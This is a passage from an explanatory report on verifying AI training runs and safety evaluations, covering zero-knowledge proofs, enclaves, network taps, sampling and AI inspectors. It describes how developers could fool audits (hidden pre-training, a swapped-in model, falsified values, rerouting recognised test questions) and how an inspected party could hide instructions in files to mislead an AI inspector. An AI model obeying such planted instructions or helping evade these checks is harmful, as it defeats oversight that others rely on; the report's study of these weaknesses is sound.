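VeriLoRA works on language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, but only for *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing the model's weights and training a small add-on. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has nearly 16.8 million entries, while a typical add-on for it has only 65,536. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA needs 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step on a single A100, about 1,000 times as long as the step takes. Commitments take another 156 to 554 seconds. For a 7-billion-parameter model, one proof uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles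 one layer at a time.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds rules about data. The developer cannot produce a valid proof if it uses an example that the agreed policy excludes, skips an update, changes a training setting or exceeds a quota for some type of data. The proof does not reveal which examples the developer used. Xia and colleagues list 17 to 31 seconds per step for this system on two to four GPUs, but the published results do not include the model's size.

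Some systems prove only one property of the training. VeriDP proves that a developer limited the influence of each example on the model and added random noise, a common way to protect the privacy of people in a data set. It takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example for models with up to 11.2 million parameters. The ZkAudit system from the previous section first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can then ask for the result of almost any function of those weights and data.

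### What a complete proof would cost

Training a large model from scratch, called *pre-training*, takes far more computation than adding a LoRA. If the proof also cost 1,000 times as much as the training, proving a run that cost $100 million would cost $100 billion.

Other estimates are much higher. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute an estimate of about 500,000 times the cost of training to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). At that rate, the same proof would cost $50 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also cite the paper for the objection that such a proof would expose the model's architecture. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, ranging from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, but do not include zero-knowledge proofs among them.

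In most existing systems, proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that the public verification algorithm contains the procedure.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that both problems come from how researchers have built these proofs so far, and that a different design could avoid them. Their paper outlines such a design but does not present a working system.

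### The blueprint

It covers the pre-training of *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token. An inspection would go as follows:

1. The developer commits to a specification of the training procedure, the data set and the initial weights.
2. It trains the model in a way that gives exactly the same numbers if it repeats a step.
3. At every step, it publishes Merkle roots of intermediate values and links them in a chain of hashes.
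4. Devices on the cables between servers record hashes of the data that pass through.
5. After the developer can no longer change these records, the auditor picks steps and values at random.
6. The developer repeats the chosen computations and uses a zkVM to prove that they agree with the records.
7. Each proof also updates a running total, such as the number of operations so far, and shows that it is below an agreed cap.

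The specification lists the model's layers, number format and optimiser, the order of the data, and how the chips communicate. It is part of the witness, and the zkVM's public program can read any specification, so the program does not reveal the architecture. The auditor could still work out the number of layers and the model's approximate size from the published records.

Before the training run starts, the auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that the result follows from the specification. This shows that the cluster can run what the specification describes.

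The proof does not show that the initial weights were random. A developer could spend months training a model in secret, then commit to the result as its "initial" weights, leaving the earlier training out of the official count. The natural fix is to generate the initial weights from a public random number by an agreed method, so that the developer can prove where they came from. The blueprint leaves this to a later upgrade, whose details are not yet worked out.

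### Getting the same numbers twice

Floating-point results can depend on the order of additions because the computer rounds each result to a limited number of digits. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on which part of the computation finishes first. An honest developer who repeated a step could therefore get slightly different values, whose hashes would not match the published roots. To prevent this, the blueprint requires the developer to add the numbers in a fixed order.

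Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown from this while training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs. It was 1.6 per cent for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 per cent for 4,096 and 8.2 per cent for 8,192.

Large clusters also split single matrix multiplications across the chips in a server, which requires the chips to exchange large messages. When the researchers tested this exchange, the settings that fixed the order reduced transfer speed by 64 to 89 per cent. The researchers propose writing a special program to avoid this loss.

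Rounding also rules out the sumcheck method from the earlier sections, which relies on exact arithmetic. Proving an integer version of the model, as older systems do, would not show what the GPUs computed during training. The blueprint instead gives the zkVM ready-made equations that reproduce the rounding, about 90 for each multiplication and addition. Without sumcheck, the zkVM has to repeat the arithmetic for every value it checks, so it can check only a sample.

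### Taps on the cables

If the developer supplied all the records, it could publish consistent hashes for a harmless run while its cluster did something else. The blueprint therefore also collects records from *network taps*. Each tap copies the data passing between servers and hashes it into its own Merkle tree.

When the auditor asks about a value that crossed a cable, the developer has to prove that the same value appears under both the developer's root and the tap's root. To fake a run, the developer would have to send the fake run's messages over the real network, where the tap would record them along with the real run's messages.

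The auditor could own and install the taps. A quicker option is to use programmable network cards that sign a report of their own software, but both sides would then have to trust the cards' manufacturer.

Both options need further work. A tap would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and its design should be open so both sides can inspect it. The software that moves data between GPUs doesn't use a stable public format, so an auditor cannot yet reliably match the bytes on a cable to values in the model.

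Baker and colleagues describe further difficulties with taps. Seeing all the traffic between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware, some of it in the same package as the chips. Taps are also useless if the traffic is encrypted and the developer does not share the key. The developer has reason to fear that a tap could be used to spy on it or sabotage its cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the design, take some of the taps apart and limit what the taps can transmit.

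Taps can be used without zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also combines taps with random samples from committed records, but it proposes examining the samples on isolated computers and using zero-knowledge proofs only if they become the better choice.

### Answering a challenge

The auditor commits to a secret random number before training and reveals it only after the developer's records are final. This number determines which sample the auditor checks, so neither side can adjust its choices to the other's.

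Suppose the sample includes one output of a matrix multiplication in step 40,000. The developer loads its saved weights for that step and repeats the computation. It then gives the zkVM the row of inputs and the column of weights that produced the output. The zkVM checks these numbers against the Merkle roots, multiplies and adds them in the committed order, and compares the result with the committed output. For a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the row can have 16,384 numbers. Checking one output then takes about 1.5 million equations.

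The developer has to keep the weights from every step the auditor might sample, and one copy takes about 810 gigabytes. The last 100 steps would fill 81 terabytes, which is manageable for a large cluster, but all 100,000 steps would fill 81 petabytes. The developer could store occasional copies and recompute the steps between them, or the auditor could choose its samples in stages during the run, before the developer deletes each set of weights.

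Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost for a run of 100,000 steps and $100 million:

| Challenge | Cost of one | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total of $326,000 is about 0.33 per cent of the training budget. Adding the slowdown from fixed-order arithmetic and the hashing gives the blueprint's overall estimate of 2 to 10 per cent.

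These figures are consistent with the pessimistic estimates for a complete proof. An average step in this run costs $1,000 to train and $14,000 to prove, so proving every step would cost $1.4 billion. Even these "full-step" proofs check only a sample of the values in each step. According to the blueprint, checking every value would take roughly 100,000 times as many equations, which would make the proof cost more than a million times as much as the training. The proposed design is cheap because it leaves almost all of the training unchecked, so its value depends on what can be detected by checking samples.

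### What the samples catch

If a developer falsifies a share *f* of the values in a table and the auditor checks *k* values at random, the auditor misses every false value with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The blueprint recommends checking 4,605 values for most tables.

| Share of values falsified | Chance that 4,605 checks find one | Checks needed for a 99 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
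| 1% | All but certain (about 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of a miss) | 459 |
| 0.1% | 99% | About 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 37% | About 46,000 |
| 0.001% | 4.5% | About 460,000 |

The output of one layer for a text of 2,048 tokens is a table of about 33.6 million values. A developer could falsify about 3,400 of them and probably escape notice, even if the auditor checked that table. Doing so repeatedly is riskier, because an auditor who checked ten such tables would miss all the false values only about 1 per cent of the time.

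To find a false step, the auditor also has to pick it for checking. If 1 per cent of the steps are false, a random sample of 1,000 has a more than 99.99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one step in 100,000 is false, the chance is 1 per cent.

A sample of that size would exceed the budget above. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that 500 to 1,000 random challenges would cost $7 million to $14 million, or 7 to 14 per cent of the cost of training. The ten full-step proofs in the cheaper plan would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a particular false step. The smaller challenges are more likely to test that step, but might check a part of it that is correct.

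### What one false step could achieve

A developer could replace the whole model with one false step. The records link each set of weights to the next through the update, but the zkVM checks this link only in the steps the auditor samples. A developer could train another model on undeclared computers, insert its weights at step 70,000 and follow the rules from then on, so all later steps would pass any check. Most of the final model's abilities would come from training that the auditor never saw.

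The auditor could make this trick harder with little extra work by checking a few random weights in every update, because swapping in other weights would change nearly all of them. The developer might respond by inventing a gradient that leads to the weights it wants. But optimisers such as Adam limit how far a weight can move in one step, so the developer would have to spread the change over many steps, which would make the change easier to detect.

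Smaller changes are harder to assess. In a model with 405 billion weights, 0.01 per cent is about 40 million weights, four times as many as in Kaizen's entire network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out the smallest change that a cheat would find worth making.

Hardware errors make auditing harder. Large clusters suffer about one undetected computing error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of 10 million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 of them. If the auditor sampled one, an honest developer could not reproduce the published value. An auditor who treated every mismatch as fraud would eventually accuse an honest developer, but tolerating a few would make cheating easier to hide. The blueprint lists distinguishing hardware errors from cheating as an open problem.

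### Computation, data and missing phases

This method works best for limits on total computation, because a developer has to cheat on a large scale to gain much. The specification determines how many operations a step takes, and each proof adds them to the running total. Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If its training had consisted of 100,000 equal steps, the total would have passed the EU's threshold in step 26,316. A developer that had promised to stay below the threshold could not have given a valid proof for that step or any later one.

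The developer could try to hide extra work within the declared run:

- If it trains a larger model than it declared, the shapes of its weight tables will not match the specification.
- If it trains for more steps, the taps will count more exchanges between servers than there are steps in the record.
- If it secretly doubles the data, half of the examples will be missing from the committed data set. Each random check then has a 50 per cent chance of revealing this, and seven checks have a 99 per cent chance.

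Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only for these tricks would cost $15,000 to $25,000, but the checks would miss earlier training hidden in the initial weights or a model swapped in halfway through.

Claims about data are harder to enforce. The developer can prove that a public program for detecting, say, dangerous biology flagged less than a given share of the data. As with the list of hazardous DNA, the proof is only as good as that program. A developer could rewrite forbidden documents until the program no longer flagged them, and the model might still learn their contents. Rewriting would also get around a list of excluded texts if the proof checks only for exact copies.

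A proof that training did not include a particular phase applies only to the model at the end of the record. The developer could still apply reinforcement learning to that model outside the record. This would change the model's weights, so customers would also need the proof described in the previous section, which shows that their answers came from the committed model.

### Models and clusters the blueprint does not cover

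Several leading models are *mixture-of-experts* models rather than dense ones. They have many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for any one token. The choice of experts depends on the text, so the developer cannot list the exact computation in advance. The records would also have to include every choice, and the specification would need a rule for breaking ties between experts.

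Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because the model produces its own training examples during the run, so the developer cannot commit to them at the start. The developer could instead commit to the random numbers that the model will use to write its answers, which would make the answers reproducible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a simple program can determine the reward. In many other cases a second model determines the reward, and the developer would have to prove how it trained that model too. Until someone solves this, a developer could use the blueprint to show that a dense model was trained without reinforcement learning, but a developer that used reinforcement learning could not prove how much computation it took.

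The taps record only the traffic between servers. Chips in the same server exchange data over their own links, so the taps don't record work that stays inside one server. Secure hardware in the GPUs might be able to sign a record of the traffic inside a server, but current versions are too slow and lack the necessary interface.

Developers increasingly spread one training run over several data centres. Different companies may control the connections between them, and an auditor would have to combine records from many network taps whose clocks are slightly out of sync.

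### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

Researchers have demonstrated zero-knowledge proofs of backpropagation for models with more than a million parameters. Kaizen proved a training step for a network with 10 million parameters, and VeriLoRA covers the backward pass in models with up to 13 billion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call such a proof the riskiest of the thirteen open problems in their blueprint. In one passage, they write that nobody has ever demonstrated one for a model with at least a million parameters, which is wrong as worded and contradicts their own description of VeriLoRA in their review of earlier work.

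A second passage makes the narrower claim that nobody has done this for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. None of these systems is a counterexample. Kaizen's network recognises images, and VeriLoRA converts the model to integers and updates only the add-on. VeriLoRA still has to pass the error back through the frozen layers, but it can skip the multiplications used to calculate changes to their weights.

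Earlier work therefore gives good reason to think that backpropagation can be proved in large models. No one has yet tested whether a zkVM can reproduce the GPU's rounding exactly through a whole training step with an acceptable amount of computation. The blueprint's first goal is a language model with a million parameters, about 1/3,000 the size of the smallest model reported for VeriLoRA.

### How firm the estimates are

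The slowdown from fixed-order arithmetic is the best supported of the figures behind the 2 to 10 per cent, but the researchers measured it on a model about 58 times smaller than Llama 3.1. The estimate for hashing, 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, assumes a more efficient program than the current one, which adds 1.6 to 3.3 per cent. The estimate for the proofs assumes that each GPU can handle a million equations per second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge may be optimistic. It also assumes that a single multiplication and addition takes 90 equations, but the number might be between 50 and 150.

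They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, around the middle of 2029, and estimate that special chips for verification would take six to ten years. The shorter schedule requires several research communities to make progress on the open problems at the same time. If the floating-point proof of backpropagation turned out to be infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol, and the 36-month estimate would no longer apply.

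## Other ways to check a secret, and whom each requires you to trust

Complete proofs of large training runs still take far too much computation to be practical. Evaluation proofs keep the developer's weights secret but not the auditor's questions, so an auditor who wants to reuse those questions needs another method.

Other methods can also be much faster than zero-knowledge proofs. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that a small statistical model made one prediction in 4.7 microseconds, while a zero-knowledge proof of that prediction took 594 milliseconds, about 126,000 times as long. They cite tests in which image-recognition networks took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as normal when run inside a trusted execution environment. However, using such an environment requires the parties to trust the company that made the chip.

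### Trusting a chip maker

A trusted execution environment, or *enclave*, can sign a reading from a database, and it can also run a whole AI model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it, so the computer's owner can copy the memory but not read it.

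Two parties with secrets could use an enclave like this:

1. They agree on a program, such as one that runs a model on test questions and outputs only the score.
2. One of them starts an enclave with this program.
3. Each sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number and a hash of the enclave's software. The random number shows that the report is new.
4. Each party compares the hash with the one it expects, and sends its secret over an encrypted connection only if they match.
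5. The enclave runs the program, sends out the score and shuts down.

As with a zkVM, the parties have to match the hash to source code they can read. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend *reproducible builds*, which produce exactly the same file no matter who compiles the code. But the chip's lowest-level software is not public, so the parties have to trust the manufacturer for that software as well as for the keys.

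Trask and colleagues put the slowdown below 5 per cent. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites benchmarks showing a slowdown below 7 per cent.

If the computer's owner can attack the chip directly, the owner could break the enclave without the chip maker's help, although Trask and colleagues say the two would have to collude. Published physical attacks have weakened the guarantees of these chips. An owner who extracted the signing key could sign reports about programs that never ran. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers enclaves probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on them to keep state secrets from the United States or China.

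The time a model takes to answer can also leak information, because long answers take longer to generate than short ones. Duddu and He prevent this by making the model generate the same number of tokens every time. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) add in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips do not protect their memory the way enclaves on ordinary processors do. The parties therefore also have to isolate the machine physically.

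### The OpenMined pilot

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing on other people's private data, tested secure enclaves with the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and the AI developer Anthropic. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe this as, to their knowledge, the first practical test of H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

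The two sides used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology data set, in place of the institute's confidential questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that both the model and the data were public, although Harack writes that the code ran on private data from several organisations.

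Each organisation put its file on its own server, together with a fake file in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the fakes, and both organisations reviewed and approved it. They then sent the real files over encrypted connections to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which ran GPT-2 on the five rows. The results went only to the researcher who had started the evaluation.

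Both sides could read the code and a log of every action, but neither received the other's real file. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which would have been a serious leak if the model had been secret.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. These timings support the argument in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) that routine outside scrutiny will need simpler bureaucracy as well as better infrastructure.

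### A test with real secrets

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced tests in which both sides had something to keep secret. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. According to OpenMined, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

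Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code, which makes the code hard to approve. OpenMined's software lets a party black out a passage if an automatic check confirms that the passage calls only approved functions. These are basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send data anywhere.

This did not fully work for Gemini. Google's code relied on its own private functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that it could not check everything. The enclave also ran on Google's cloud, Google's services signed and verified the report about its software, and outsiders could not reproduce the exact builds of its operating system. The evaluators therefore depended at several points on the company whose model they were testing. The arrangement protects well against test questions slipping into training data by accident, but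 less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them.

### Splitting a secret between servers

In *secure multi-party computation*, which needs no special chip, the parties split their secrets among several servers so that no single server can read them, as SecureDNA does with its key.

Suppose three developers had 4, 9 and 2 safety incidents and want to know the total without revealing their own numbers. Each splits its number into two random-looking parts that add up to it modulo 97, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. The first developer sends 60 to one server and 41 to the other, because they add up to 101, which has a remainder of 4. The second sends 30 and 76, and the third sends 88 and 11. The first server's parts add up to 81 modulo 97, and the second's add up to 31. The sum of these is 112, which has a remainder of 15, the correct total. Each server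 sees only random-looking numbers, but if the two servers shared the parts they received, they could work out every developer's count.

Two rivals can each run one server. Neither then has to rely on an outsider for secrecy, because neither rival's server could reveal the other side's secret without that side's help.

Addition is easy, but the servers have to exchange messages for every multiplication, and a language model needs billions of multiplications. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite 30 seconds and gigabytes of traffic for one run of an image-recognition network, and 22.1 seconds for one token from a language model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, an answer of 500 tokens takes about three hours. Duddu and He give a figure of hundreds of seconds per token for cryptographic methods that keep a language model's data private.

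With *homomorphic encryption*, which the warhead researchers also proposed, an auditor could send encrypted questions to a developer, who would run the model without being able to read the questions or answers. But the developer could run a different model, and the auditor could not tell from the decrypted answers.

Many multi-party protocols assume that everyone follows the rules. Zero-knowledge proofs can remove the need for that assumption by having each party commit to its secret at the start and prove that it computed every message from that secret as the rules require. This adds computation to methods that are already slow, and it still would not show that a developer had reported its true number of incidents.

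### Running a sample again

A developer can also repeat part of its work on a computer that both sides trust. As in the blueprint for training proofs, it commits to its records as it works, and the verifier later picks a random sample. The developer then brings the data for that sample to a jointly guarded cluster instead of producing a proof. The cluster repeats the computation, compares the results with the commitments, and releases only the verdict. Harack proposes a neutral data centre of this kind for secrets too sensitive for today's enclaves.

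Repeating a sample of training steps is much cheaper than proving it. For the $100 million training run in the previous section, repeating 1,000 steps would cost about $1 million plus the cost of the cluster, instead of $14 million to prove them. Repeating the steps would also check every value in them.

A cluster that neither side can bug is hard to build. Both sides have to inspect the hardware before it is installed and guard the room afterwards, and nothing that has held secret data can leave without both sides' consent. Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the things states still have to build. They also want tests for data and code that a cheater has designed to pass a check that repeats only part of the work. Honest developers need the fixed-order arithmetic described earlier, or their own results may not match when the work is repeated.

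### Letting providers check each other

If several providers run the same computation, a referee can settle a disagreement with very little work. Suppose two providers train the same model for 100,000 steps from the same starting weights and report different final weights. Each has committed to a hash of its weights after every step. The referee asks both for the hash at step 50,000. If the hashes agree, the dispute lies in the second half, and if they differ, it lies in the first. The referee keeps halving the range this way, and after 17 questions it has found one step that both providers started with the same weights and finished with different ones. It then reruns that step to see who was wrong.

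The method catches any error that affects the result, as long as at least one provider is honest and the referee is competent. Paying two providers doubles the cost. The bigger problem for rivals is that each provider needs the complete model and data, so the method suits a customer who outsources work better than it suits a developer with secret weights. But a provider can give the referee a zero-knowledge proof of the disputed step instead of revealing it.

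### Recognising a model by its answers

None of this shows which model a company serves to the public. One inexpensive way to check is to compare the public model's answers statistically with those of the approved model. Language models usually choose words partly at random, and each model chooses particular words with its own frequencies. Suppose the approved model starts its answer to an unusual question with "Yes" 60 per cent of the time, while a cheaper model does so 50 per cent of the time. About 270 answers are enough to tell the two apart with a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction.

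Such a *fingerprint* reveals only what any customer could see. But the verifier first needs a sample of answers from the approved model, which could come from an enclave or an evaluation proof. A provider that recognises the repeated question could send it to the approved model and everything else to a cheaper one. Small changes to a model, including ones that make it more dangerous, may also leave its fingerprint almost unchanged.

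### Inspectors who promise secrecy

Human inspectors can notice what nobody thought to put in a formal rule, such as a second synthesizer in the next room. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace technical methods that are not ready yet.

Inspectors also remember what they see. Harack contrasts them with programs, which both sides can read in full beforehand and design to retain no information. The StubHub case, in which one side tried to hire the neutral expert, shows why a promise of secrecy may not be enough. Inspectors are therefore most useful for jobs that do not expose the main secret, such as counting chips, checking seals and watching someone take a sample.

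### An AI system as inspector

Shumailov and colleagues propose using an AI model as an inspector that can exercise judgement but retains nothing it reads. The two sides agree on the model, its written instruction, the files it may read and the answers it may give. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data carelessly. The model reads the company's code and database inside a sealed environment and can output only "YES" or "NO", after which the environment erases everything.

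This method could check things that no agreed list or formula can express. A model could read a laboratory's notebooks and judge whether the work looks like vaccine research or weapons research, the distinction on which compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention depends. In another example from Shumailov and colleagues, a model could judge whether two research groups are working on the same idea. It could also judge whether a developer has rewritten forbidden documents to get them past a filter.

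Scher and Thiergart write that a mutually trusted AI system "could allow zero-knowledge verification of complex properties". The phrase describes the aim well, but the method does not meet the definition, for three reasons:

- A zero-knowledge proof needs a public program that decides whether a witness is valid. "These notebooks describe peaceful work" has no such program, so there is no exact statement to prove. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully prove completeness or soundness for such a system, because human language is too imprecise.
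- In a zero-knowledge proof, only the prover needs to see the witness. Here, the AI system reads it too, so secrecy depends on the system and the machine around it.
- A wrong verdict can give away more than the truth of the claim. If the model wrongly says "YES" whenever a file mentions a certain chemical, a verifier who knows this learns whether the chemical is there.

A developer could add a zero-knowledge proof that the agreed model, given the committed files and the agreed instruction, answered "NO". A verifier would then not need to trust the machine that ran the model, but the model's answer could still be wrong.

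### What the system would have to show first

Shumailov and colleagues tested how well a model could stand in for a verifier on the three-colouring puzzle. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand random graphs with 5 to 25 points and asked whether the proposed colourings were valid. It answered correctly only 35 per cent of the time. When it accepted a colouring, it was right 83 per cent of the time, but it accepted only 14 per cent of the valid ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current models. The model did better when it wrote a program to check the colouring, which suggests that any check a program can do should be left to a program.

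For the remaining questions, both sides would need evidence that the system judges well. Each could plant known violations in test files, much as test sets for DNA screening include known hazards. But a cheat would look for a kind of violation that the tests did not include. The inspected party also writes the files, so it could hide instructions in them or word its records to mislead the model.

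The choice of model makes this harder. If the weights are public, both sides can confirm which model is running and search it for hidden preferences, but a cheat can also test files on its own copy until it finds some that pass. Keeping the weights secret makes such testing harder, but then at least one side has to trust a model it cannot examine. A government would have good reason to refuse if a company in the rival country had trained it.

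They would also have to show that nothing except the verdict gets out. This is much harder when the model can give full written answers, as in a prototype by Duddu and He that runs language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in an enclave. Duddu and He trained the models to resist questions designed to extract secrets, and added a second model that checks each answer and a third that rewrites any answer containing a secret. They report negligible leakage and a drop of less than six percentage points on general tests. However, they used the same type of model, Qwen3-8B, to check the answers and to judge afterwards whether anything had leaked, so the judge may have missed the same leaks as the checker. Restricting the output to "YES" or "NO" would be safer, as long as the parties also limit the number of questions.

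### The methods compared

| Method | Extra cost | What it reveals | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hundreds to many thousands of times the computation | The statement; in a model test, the prover also sees the questions | The equations and the cryptography |
| Trusted execution environment | Usually below 10 per cent | The agreed output, and possibly timing | The chip maker, the software and whoever can touch the machine |
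| Multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption | Tens to hundreds of seconds per token | The agreed output | The servers not to collude and, in many versions, everyone to follow the rules |
| Repeating a sample | The cost of the sample, plus a guarded cluster | The verdict, if the room is secure | Their own guards and their checks of the hardware |
| Refereed dispute | At least one more full run | The model and data, to every provider | One honest provider and the referee |
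| Output fingerprint | A few hundred answers | Nothing a customer could not see | The reference sample, and that the provider cannot recognise the questions |
| Human inspectors | Staff and time | Everything they see | Their judgement and discretion |
| AI inspector | One run of the model, plus a sealed environment | The verdict, and whatever its errors give away | The model's judgement and the environment |

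### Two developers and one safety test

Suppose two developers agree that each will test its main model on 1,000 harmful requests before releasing it. Each wants to know that the other ran the test on the right model and reported the true score, but neither will hand over its weights.

If both developers use chips from the same supplier, enclaves are the best choice, because both already depend on that supplier and a flaw in its chips would threaten them equally. The developers write the scoring program together, compile it separately and compare the hashes. Each developer loads its own weights, and the other supplies the questions, which stay secret and can be reused. The enclave signs the score together with a hash of the weights.

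The machines should be in a data centre that neither developer controls, because whoever has physical access has the best chance of breaking the chip. The enclave can also record a fingerprint of each model's answers to a few secret questions, so that each developer can later check whether the other is selling the same model. The Gemini test used only one chip, but a very large model needs many, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

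If the developers have different chip suppliers, perhaps in rival countries, each would have to accept signatures from a chip maker that the other side's government might control. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem because a proof's validity doesn't depend on the chip that produced it, and each developer can check the other's proofs on its own computer. Each would commit to its weights before receiving the questions, and the other would have to write new questions for the next test.

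zkLLMPoT takes 36 hours for a thousand texts. If that time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would take about 117 days on one GPU, or a little over a day on 100. A large developer could afford that, but nobody has shown that the method works at this size.

Until someone does, developers with very large models and different suppliers would have to use a jointly guarded cluster. They could run the test on both suppliers' chips and compare the scores, so that a rigged chip from one supplier would cause a mismatch. The two types of chip round numbers differently, so the developers would need to agree on an integer version of each model or on how large a difference to accept. Either chip could also store a copy of the weights, so the cluster should have no outside connection, and the developers should jointly destroy its chips and drives after the test.

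## Agreements between rival AI developers and states

Two developers who have already agreed on a safety test only need a way to run it. Rivals who want to limit what each of them builds must also settle what the limit is, where to look for violations and what to do about them. The case for an agreement that requires little trust has six premises:

1. Each side would accept a limit if it could check that the other side kept to it.
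2. The parties can write the limit as a rule that a program can test on declared data.
3. The declared data are true.
4. The declared data are complete.
5. The parties can afford the checks.
6. A failed or refused proof has consequences.

Zero-knowledge proofs make a limit on AI development easier to accept because each side can show that its declared data obey the rule without opening its files. Whether those data are true depends on anchors outside the proof, as in nuclear warhead verification. The overhead may be acceptable if the untested design for proving claims about AI training works as its designers expect. The other conditions for an agreement depend more on politics, law and the search for hidden computers.

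### Would the rivals accept a limit?

Many people who build AI say that it is moving too fast. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that none of their companies wants to slow down first because a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

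In a 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked governments to step in. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress replied with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. One recommendation is faster work on verification technology, so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. The summary of this recommendation does not single out zero-knowledge proofs or any other method. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, and they want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

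The companies' own commitments rely on human evaluators and auditors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Evaluators and auditors could use cryptographic tools, but a rival company or government would still have to trust their reports.

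The United States and China have agreed to less. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that, after the September summit in Washington, both governments announced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither statement it quotes mentions verification, and the two use different names for the technology, which the White House now calls "super intelligence". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). That exchange could lead to a shared test, but it would not let either side check the other's models.

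Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days earlier. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump as favouring "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but also saying that "whoever wins SI wins". The two leaders are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

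Trump's second remark points to a weakness in the first premise. A government that expects a lasting advantage from winning has little reason to accept a limit, however well it could check the other side. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which the two states can keep building but must declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The warning each would get of the other's activities is attractive if neither can be sure that a small lead will last, but a state confident of its lead would give up some of it by joining.

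### Writing the limit as a rule

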